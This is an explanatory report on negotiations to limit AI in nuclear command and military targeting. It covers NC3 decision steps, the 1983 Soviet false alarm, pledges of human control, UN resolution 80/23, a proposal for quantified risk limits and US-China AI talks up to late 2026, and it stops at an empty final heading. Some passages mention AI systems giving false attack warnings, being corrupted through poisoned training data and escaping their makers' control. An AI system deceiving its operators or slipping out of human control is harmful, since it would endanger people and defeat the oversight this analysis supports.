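# Negotiating international limits on AI in nuclear and military decisions

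## Where AI enters nuclear and military decisions

Governments have spent more than a decade trying to agree on where artificial intelligence (AI) may be used in decisions about nuclear weapons and the use of force, and which decisions a person must make. American and Chinese presidents have raised the matter at summits, the UN General Assembly has voted on it, and diplomats in Geneva have argued for years over weapons that select their own targets. Most of what these talks have produced rests on the principle that a person should decide. How much that principle limits AI depends on where in the decision process software is used. A launch order follows sensing, judging and planning, and a person can approve the order after software has shaped every earlier step.

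Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the orders.

### A nuclear decision, step by step

The American version is the easiest to follow in public documents. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it through an imagined Russian first strike.

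The warning process begins with infrared satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust and ground radars that then track its flight. US practice calls for independent sources to confirm each other, so that one faulty instrument alone cannot raise a credible alarm. An AI tool at this step would merge readings from many sensors and distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. This would extend an old practice, since American warning satellites were already recognising missile plumes automatically in the 1970s.

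Officers then assess the warning in a series of scripted conferences, which bring in more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. In 1979, a training tape fed false attack data into the US warning system, and officers held a first conference but did not escalate the alarm further. An intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes, and a missile from a nearby submarine may leave only a few. Software that gave a clearer picture sooner would leave leaders more time to confer, but it could also tempt them to act sooner.

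AI could also help prepare the options that commanders choose from. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, keeps a library of pre-planned strikes and can adapt them to a crisis. AI could simulate an adversary's reactions or suggest responses the planners had missed. Commanders would still decide, but only among the options presented to them. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a column for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2026) worries that algorithm-generated menus could leave out the more creative ways of defusing a crisis.

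In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president carries a card of codes to prove his identity. Software could summarise the situation or recommend a course of action. One of the gravest risks Hays lists is that a leader will treat such a recommendation as authoritative because time is short.

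After the president decides, the Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into short encrypted messages and sends them by several radio and satellite routes. AI could spot jamming and reroute the messages faster than any operator. But poor rerouting might cut a key official out of the conversation and unintentionally shift authority in practice.

Crews check the codes in a launch order, and two people must act to carry it out. Electronic locks keep most American warheads from arming without the right code. AI could help verify that an order is authentic. But the locks' designers meant them to slow the process down, and software built for speed works against that.

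### The false alarm of September 1983

The sensor step failed shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. In a bunker south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the centre that checked warnings from Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time refining a system that had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. The Soviet military wanted the satellites because radars alone gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning, and satellites might extend that to 30.

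According to the reconstruction in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite on watch that night was almost 32,000 kilometres up, in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like rocket exhaust. As different clouds caught the light, the number of launches reported rose from one to five. The satellite's designers had chosen its low viewing angle to suppress reflected sunlight, but they had not foreseen that this angle would produce glare near the equinox.

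Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he believed the United States would open a war only with a massive strike, and the system had reported just five missiles. Popular accounts overstate his role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war, because several levels of command stood above him and Soviet plans called for waiting until warheads had exploded on Soviet soil. Still, he overruled a machine's report of an attack by considering more than its sensor data.

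AI could quite possibly have helped at the sensor step. Soviet engineers later changed the system's hardware and software to filter out such reflections, and apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from another angle. A system that learns from examples could also learn to filter out the reflections, but in 1983 nobody had the examples. The assessment step is harder. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a 2023 article on an earlier American episode, points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and so cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. Petrov had worked on the algorithms and had grounds to doubt them. An officer who knew less about the software, and had seen it be right for years, would find it harder to reject its warning. Researchers call this tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement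 automation bias.

### Conventional strikes

A conventional strike follows similar steps: find a target, identify it, choose a weapon, approve the attack, fire, and check the damage. But nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes, while conventional forces must repeatedly hunt moving targets, and software saves them a great deal of time. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance data with AI. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers, American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and sort them for attack, and US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran used AI in tracking and targeting tankers and American helicopters.

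Most AI used in nuclear and military decisions appears to be decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The same image-recognition model could be used in both. For example, it could mark a truck on an analyst's screen before a commander approves a strike, or guide an autonomous drone into the truck without that approval.

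The distinction depends on whether a person acts between recognition and attack, not on how much thought that person gives the decision. Ten thousand targets in four weeks is more than 350 a day. Hays warns that nominal human oversight often fails under time pressure and complexity, and cites the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner, Iran Air 655. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the decision to fire while using an automated combat system.

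### The blurred edge of NC3

Conventional systems matter to the nuclear question because they are hard to separate from nuclear ones. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reports that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. A far larger number of networks, aircraft, sensors and databases, belonging to all the services, feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, adds that the line between conventional and nuclear systems is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states.

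Satellites show how hard it is to separate nuclear systems from conventional and civilian ones. The American military certifies its most protected communications satellites to carry nuclear orders but uses them mainly for conventional traffic. Most of its sensors for detecting nuclear explosions are on GPS satellites, which also guide civilian cars.

Hays explains why it is getting harder to define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as the systems that have passed formal tests for nuclear use. The Pentagon is deploying large constellations of cheaper sensors that may contribute to nuclear warning without any nuclear certification. The certification rules are also secret, so a rival government could not use them to tell what an agreement covered.

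The phrase "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading does not cover an image-recognition model in an ordinary intelligence unit, even if its output reaches the president in a briefing. Shanahan thinks leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading, and wants disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. The broad reading covers much of a modern military's computing, which no major power seems likely to give up.

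### How far AI has already gone

There is little public information about how militaries use AI today, and people who follow the subject closely disagree. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing to integrate AI tools" into both their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. The AI Frontiers commentary says that militaries are adopting AI quickly, but not for nuclear decisions. It argues that no data exist to teach a machine to fight a nuclear war, that an enemy could manipulate the machine's inputs, and above all that political leaders do not hand over the most important decision of their lives. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

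American officials have said enough to complicate both accounts. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of opportunities to move towards adopting it in "the nuclear systems architecture". He also promised a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a system cannot complete a given action until a person approves it, for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. That testimony sits awkwardly beside Shanahan's judgement, six months later, that there was "no evidence" of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. (He considered indirect integration, through neighbouring systems, all but certain.)

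Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, was less specific. At a symposium in August 2026, he listed modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's tasks but did not link the two, Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Hays, writing in January 2026, found no explicit American policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of NC3.

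Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are talking about different steps. Kimball is talking about information and options, and Cotton's testimony supports him there, at least for the United States. But "racing" overstates the evidence, and his column identifies no particular system in any of the three countries. The sceptics are talking about the decision to launch, and nobody has produced evidence of a state giving that decision to a machine. Their Chinese procurement study is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because an army is unlikely to reveal its most secret nuclear projects in published tenders. A leader's reluctance to give up the final decision also doesn't prevent errors at the sensor and warning steps, where the trouble began in 1983.

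### What states can sign, and what makes a limit work

A government that wants to limit these uses of AI can choose among commitments of very different strength. A treaty is legally binding on the states that join it and can provide for inspections. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

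UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that generally do not bind member states, and their influence depends largely on which states voted for and against them. In a political declaration, states commit themselves publicly without taking on a legal duty, which makes it quicker to negotiate than a treaty and easier to abandon. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or advance notice of missile tests, require even less of states. They are meant to prevent misunderstanding without changing either side's forces. A national pledge is a government's statement of its own policy, which it can withdraw without anyone else's agreement.

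Any of these may help build a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. Some commitments aim for something harder, a red line, which is a use of AI that states rule out altogether rather than agree to handle with care. For a red line to work, the text has to define the act precisely enough that two governments would agree on whether it had happened. Each government also needs a way to check whether the other is complying, which arms controllers call verification.

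The risks that Hays ranks highest fit these demands unevenly. One is a nuclear strike that AI directs without human authorisation, which a treaty could name because it is an act. Another is that a leader under time pressure defers to a machine's recommendation, which no inspector could detect because it is closer to a state of mind. This difference may be why diplomacy has concentrated on AI launching nuclear weapons by itself. Perry World House notes that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow, though they have not yet formally committed to renouncing it.

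States also have no agreed definition of "human in the loop." It could mean that a president confirms the launch, or that a person also checks every warning that leads to that decision. Two states could both accept the phrase and run quite different systems. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because there are no agreed definitions, rules or accountability mechanisms behind it. Verifying compliance may be the hardest problem. Governments can count ships and missiles, but as AI Frontiers points out, a rival's AI capabilities are much harder to estimate.

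### Early December 2026

When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, no treaty specifically limited AI in nuclear command or in conventional weapons, though the UN General Assembly had passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025. The two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

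In Geneva that same week, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they agreed to keep talking on terms weakened by American and Russian opposition, and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

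## Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons and the 2025 UN resolution

A government can limit AI in nuclear command without negotiation by announcing its own policy. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statements differ widely in scope. In December 2025, 118 members of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution demanding human control of all nuclear command systems, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

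### What the nuclear states have promised

The Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the official statement of American nuclear policy, to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France had made almost the same promise that summer in a joint working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is normally held every five years. The NPT, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (those three, Russia and China). Its other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members undertake to pursue disarmament. The rest of the treaty's members never had to accept or reject the three governments' promise, because it was made in their own working paper.

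In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome the same statement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is much narrower than the Western statement.

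A year later, India's delegate said while explaining a vote at the UN that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" (transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Russia made no such statement when it explained its own vote. According to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), Pakistan's reasons for its vote concerned the scope of the UN text, not Pakistan's own policy.

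The table compares the wordings with the steps of a nuclear decision: warning, assessment, preparing options, deciding, sending the order and carrying it out.

| Text | Key words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | All steps, where the action is "critical" |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" for actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | All steps, where the action is "critical" |
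| United States and China, 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Deciding |
| India, 2025 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans" | Deciding |
| UN resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | "Human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | All steps, with control and oversight undefined |
| UN resolution 80/23, paragraph 2 | Such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use | Deciding |

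The Lima sentence does not cover systems that warn of an attack or advise on a response. Software could merge satellite and radar readings, report an attack, rank the possible responses and put one at the top of a screen. If a president with six minutes left to decide approved it, a person would have made the decision, and both governments would have kept their pledge.

The Western formula covers earlier steps because it includes the word "informing". If a warning or a list of options is critical to what the president knows, a person has to take part in producing it. The word "executing" extends the pledge to sending and carrying out the order. But each government judges for itself which actions are critical, and it could decide that a program for filtering sunlight out of satellite images is not. "Involvement" is also a weak requirement by itself, since an officer watching a screen would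 meet it. The strength of the joint version therefore depends on "control", which the three governments left undefined.

Of these texts, only the American review mentions ending nuclear use as well as starting it. An order to stop firing would have to travel through the same damaged networks as an order to launch, and software that rerouted or delayed it could prolong a war.

Even the broadest of these pledges would have changed little in September 1983, because people were already in control at every step when the false alarm came. Petrov knew the software well enough to doubt it, but none of the pledges requires that kind of knowledge.

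### What the Assembly demanded

Mexico led the effort to turn national promises into a general expectation. It began consultations in July 2025 and introduced a draft that October in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament and vote on texts before the full Assembly does. The draft eventually had sixteen sponsors, none of which has nuclear weapons. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta were original sponsors with Mexico, and ten more states, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, joined later (United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025)).

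Mexico made the draft easy to accept. It told the committee that the text would cost nothing and create no new body or process, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but thought Mexico had conceded too much. Its delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament during the consultations and that the nuclear states had still not supported it.

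The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, which call for action. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. "Demands" is about as strong a verb as the Assembly uses, but the Assembly cannot enforce the demand.

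In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to state that their systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks them to tell other governments how they are putting this into practice, voluntarily and without harm to national security. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon states" means the five that the treaty recognises. India, which has never joined the treaty, also calls itself one. It is unclear whether the paragraph applies to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

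In the third paragraph, the Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament forums. In the fourth, it puts the subject on the following year's agenda.

The preamble is more specific about the risks, listing shortened response times, distorted decision-making, malfunction, intrusion, automation bias and hallucinations (false statements that AI systems sometimes produce with apparent confidence). It also quotes the Lima sentence and the Western formula, although it attributes the formula only to Britain and France.

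The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

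America's allies split. Australia and Japan both rely on American nuclear protection, but Australia voted for the text and Japan abstained.

### Why three governments opposed their own policy

The United States, Britain and France gave their reasons in a joint statement delivered by France, *Explanation of vote* (2025). It covers nine drafts, with three sentences on this one. The three governments say they could not support the text and object that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeat their commitment to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration thus reaffirmed a promise that the Biden administration had made, while voting against a UN resolution on the same subject.

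The complaint about benefits has some basis. One paragraph of the preamble praises AI's possible uses in verifying disarmament and reducing risk, but it does not mention software that gives leaders a clearer warning or keeps communications open under attack. Those are the benefits a nuclear-armed government would care about most. India made the point more directly when it told the committee that AI could improve nuclear command systems and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

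Still, the complaint that the resolution says too little about AI's benefits does not explain a vote against it. Australia also wanted more about the opportunities and voted in favour, while Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities and abstained. Neither country has its own nuclear weapons, and that difference probably matters more than the complaint.

The resolution's text suggests a better explanation. The Western pledge applies to critical actions, as each government defines them, while the resolution applies to whole systems. For example, software that chose a radio route for a launch order would fall under the resolution even if the Pentagon considered the choice routine. The resolution's second paragraph would also have the governments explain publicly how their pledges work. A government can privately interpret a promise it made on its own and change it later,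 but other states can quote a resolution back to it.

Mennesson and Harjani, writing for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, similarly argue that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about behaviour, and that the nuclear states wanted to guard against this. That motive is an inference from the states' votes, and none of the three governments has stated it.

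The United States also objected more broadly to UN work on AI. It voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare reports that the American delegation warned the text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Britain and France neither opposed the companion resolution nor abstained on it, so their objection seems to have been specific to nuclear weapons.

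### Russia's objection and the abstentions

Russia's delegate explained its vote by calling the initiative premature, and argued that states, mainly those with nuclear weapons, should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of the wider strategic balance. The delegate also said that governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different readings.

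Some governments that supported the resolution shared part of this last concern. Switzerland regretted that the resolution did not address what human control requires specifically for nuclear weapons. It also abstained on the paragraph about technical failures, because it thought the wording confused ordinary digital faults with weaknesses particular to AI. But Russia's conclusion does not follow, because a government can describe its own procedures without an agreed definition, and the second paragraph of the resolution asks only for that description. Published descriptions would also show where governments' definitions differ.

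India abstained for reasons close to Russia's, saying that the subject was complex and that states did not yet share an understanding of its basic concepts. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan thought the resolution was too narrow because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. Pakistan also objected that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear states run these systems and how much they disclose about them.

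Mennesson and Harjani report that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear states. China's comments on a different draft, made the day before the committee voted, suggest a further reason. It said that openness about nuclear forces should be voluntary and suit each country's circumstances, and it opposed attempts to set uniform standards. It may have seen a call to publish nuclear policies as a step towards such a standard. The resolution quoted the Lima sentence, which both countries had agreed to, but the United States voted no and China abstained.

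North Korea, speaking the day before the vote, and Israel, speaking both before and after it, explained their positions only on other drafts.

Several supporters thought the text too mild. Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the word "possible" in the title because they considered the risks already real. Iran said that states must never delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems. Iran and Zimbabwe also insisted that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. This points to a disagreement underlying the whole debate, in which most of the sponsors see human control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are gone, while the nuclear states see it as part of keeping a working nuclear force.

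### The subject at the UN in 2026

Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Public reporting up to early December does not make clear whether the First Committee voted on a follow-up text. Mennesson and Harjani had seen this continuing discussion as the resolution's main value, because it gave non-nuclear states a regular occasion to ask what human control means in practice. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute, was more cautious. It described the resolution as a careful move towards lower risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

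The 2026 NPT review conference was another obvious place to raise the issue, because the treaty brings the five recognised nuclear states together with almost every other government. According to a meeting summary by Citizen Portal, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said beforehand that the review might not address military AI directly, and pointed to talks in Geneva and elsewhere. The conference ended without consensus, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022, so it produced no agreed text on AI that later negotiations could build on.

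On 4 December 2026, at the close of a conference in New York, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made the clearest new call for human control of these weapons, citing the risks from AI. No nuclear power attended, as Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reported.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Diplomats have argued mainly about who should promise human control and how widely it should apply. Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) published *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, in which they question whether the promise would make an accidental nuclear war much less likely. Both worked on nuclear risk at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute.

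Saltini and Pan call the promise to keep a human in the loop a source of false security. They accept that a machine should not launch nuclear weapons by itself, but they think that ruling this out does little about the likelier dangers. An AI system could report a threat that does not exist, or an enemy could tamper with it. Its users may be unable to tell how it reached a conclusion, and its recommendations may not fit what its commanders want. Having a person approve the final order does not remove any of these problems. Operators may trust the system too much and approve what it suggests, or trust it too little and hesitate when the warning is real.

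Their alternative comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators once relied mainly on prescriptions, such as a list of backup systems required in every reactor. A major study in 1975 estimated how likely different chains of failures were to end in an accident, and regulators used this method much more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 they had set a numerical goal that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The operator then has more freedom in how to meet the goal. The regulator illustrates the idea with skydiving, where a rule could require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without prescribing a ripcord or an automatic device.

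Saltini and Pan propose a similar approach for nuclear states. The states would first agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then set a measurable limit, such as less than a one in 10 million chance of an accidental launch per year. Each state could use AI anywhere in its command system, as long as the whole system stayed below the limit.

To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that begins with one error and branches at each point where a person or system could stop it. In one example, an AI system reports an attack that is not happening. Backup systems may correct the report. If they don't, operators may catch the error by checking the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, officers prepare strike recommendations based on the false report.

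With a further step for the leaders' decision, the calculation is

yearly risk = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

where *f* is the number of false reports per year, *p*₁ is the chance that the backup systems miss one, *p*₂ is the chance that the operators then miss it too, and *p*₃ is the chance that leaders order a strike because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software reports a false attack once in ten years and that each of the three safeguards fails once in a hundred times. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million per year, exactly at the suggested limit. Now suppose that the software has been right for so long that operators miss one false report in five. The risk rises twentyfold, to one in 500,000. The same people hold the same posts in both cases, and a human-in-the-loop pledge would treat the two systems as equal.

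A full assessment would add up the results for every kind of error that could start such a chain. If the total exceeded the limit, the government would have to remove the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards. This gives planners a reason to care about the warning and assessment steps, which the Lima sentence omits.

The proposal's weak point is the lack of data for estimating risk. Reactor engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but Mennesson and Harjani note that nuclear command offers little data for training an AI system or testing its accuracy, and that a system that does well in simulations may still struggle in a real crisis. The historical record is far too short to show a risk as low as one in 10 million. The world has gone about 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch. By a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of years without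 an event), that record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above roughly one in 27.

The safeguards may also fail together. If the main and backup systems learned from the same data, both could mistake the same reflection for a missile, and operators would be less likely to question two systems that agreed. An enemy who had corrupted an AI system's training data could also wait for a crisis to exploit the flaw. An estimate of the risk that treated such failures as independent accidents would be far too low.

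Saltini and Pan concede much of this. The method deals poorly with human behaviour and organisational culture, which is why reactor regulators still require several layers of protection whatever the calculations show. They also accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable figure too high. Nine states that each ran a risk of one in 10 million per year would together face about one chance in 11,000 of an accidental launch over a century. Saltini and Pan think trying to quantify the risk would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

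A numerical limit has further problems as an international agreement. Saltini and Pan themselves expect a state that feels weaker than its rivals to accept more risk in return for faster decisions, so states would find it hard to agree on a single number. They argue that a broad safety goal is more practical than detailed prescriptions, which are difficult to verify when they restrict software. But a rival would be even less able to confirm the estimate behind a number, because that estimate depends on the secret design of the whole command system.

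The calculation seems more useful inside a government than between governments. Military planners could use it to compare two versions of their own warning system, even if neither estimate was precise enough to satisfy a foreign state. Saltini and Pan recommend that the United States and China build on the Lima sentence by agreeing on safety goals and jointly studying how AI systems fail, before they bring in the other nuclear states. They do not ask governments to withdraw their existing promises.

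## The United States and China, from Lima to Shenzhen

The Lima sentence, which Saltini and Pan wanted the two governments to build on, remains the firmest joint commitment the United States and China have made on AI and weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Their governments added a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a rule that people must take part in military decisions. That rule would cover much more than the Lima sentence, but only the American side has described it publicly.

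### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Each side also raised a complaint that no agreement on AI safety could have settled. American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their country's AI industry.

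In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Geneva meeting stalled. They advise both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts in future. Experts cannot commit a government by themselves, and officials may need their help to know which commitments make technical sense.

Six months after Geneva, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting, so neither could later say the other had invented it. It isn't clear that the Geneva talks helped, because less is known about the bargaining over the wording than about the order of events. An American official had publicly invited China to make such a promise in May, the month of the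 talks, and Xi agreed when Biden had only two months left in office.

The promise also required little of either country, since neither was known to be letting a machine make launch decisions. *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, noted that little further cooperation followed over the next year and a half, while China worked to narrow the American lead in AI.

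### A promise to talk, May 2026

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to visit China since 2017. Analysts had said beforehand that both leaders worried about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and biological weapons designed with AI, The Standard reported. The announced result was more modest. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed Bessent's earlier statement that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. The announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date, participants or agenda. (Xinhua is China's state news agency.)

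The American account of the visit dealt mainly with trade. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the White House also listed agreements on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes that Chinese statements did not affirm. China may have agreed to them and left them out of its statements, as governments often do with awkward points, but an American report of a Chinese promise still needs checking against what Beijing published.

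Both governments adopted a new phrase, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means neither side gains by striking first. The Arms Control Association thinks the Chinese phrase has as much to do with politics and economics as with the military balance, so its use in both governments' accounts was not an agreement about weapons.

In July, while the talks were still being arranged, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed a deliberately small agenda. The two sides would exchange good technical practice on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems, without negotiating anything. The agenda would exclude American export controls, the free release of models and Chinese access to American models. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators were suspicious of the talks. They thought Washington wanted them because it feared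 losing the AI race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, and they expected more American restrictions to follow.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The weekend before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng for trade talks at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussion as part of those talks. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) recounts that the American side proposed a dialogue in which each government would tell the other about AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

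After the summit both governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel. The White House published its text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's cabinet, the State Council, published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages. The last row of the table adds a line from China's separate account of the presidents' conversation.

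| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
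| Human control | Nothing in the passage on the dialogue | AI "must be kept under human control" |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", a term researchers normally use for systems far more capable than people. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term. Chinese officials still wrote "AI" in their text the following day. This is another American claim of agreement that the Chinese text does not support, though the difference hardly matters for the dialogue because everyone knew what it was about.

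The two governments agree on the dialogue and the channel, and each described them as joint decisions. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) presents the line on human control as Xi's statement rather than a joint decision. Xi says that the two sides should maintain human control over AI, and Trump replies that AI affects the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

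Lonergan thinks Xi's line echoes the Lima sentence. The words are similar, but Xi's subject is much wider. He had told an AI forum in July that governments needed laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI research institute MIRI. He was warning about AI escaping its makers' control. A government could fully accept that warning and still let a drone choose its own targets, provided the drone did what its commanders intended.

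Trump was also less willing than Xi to talk about restraint. At the time of the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Confidence-building between rivals

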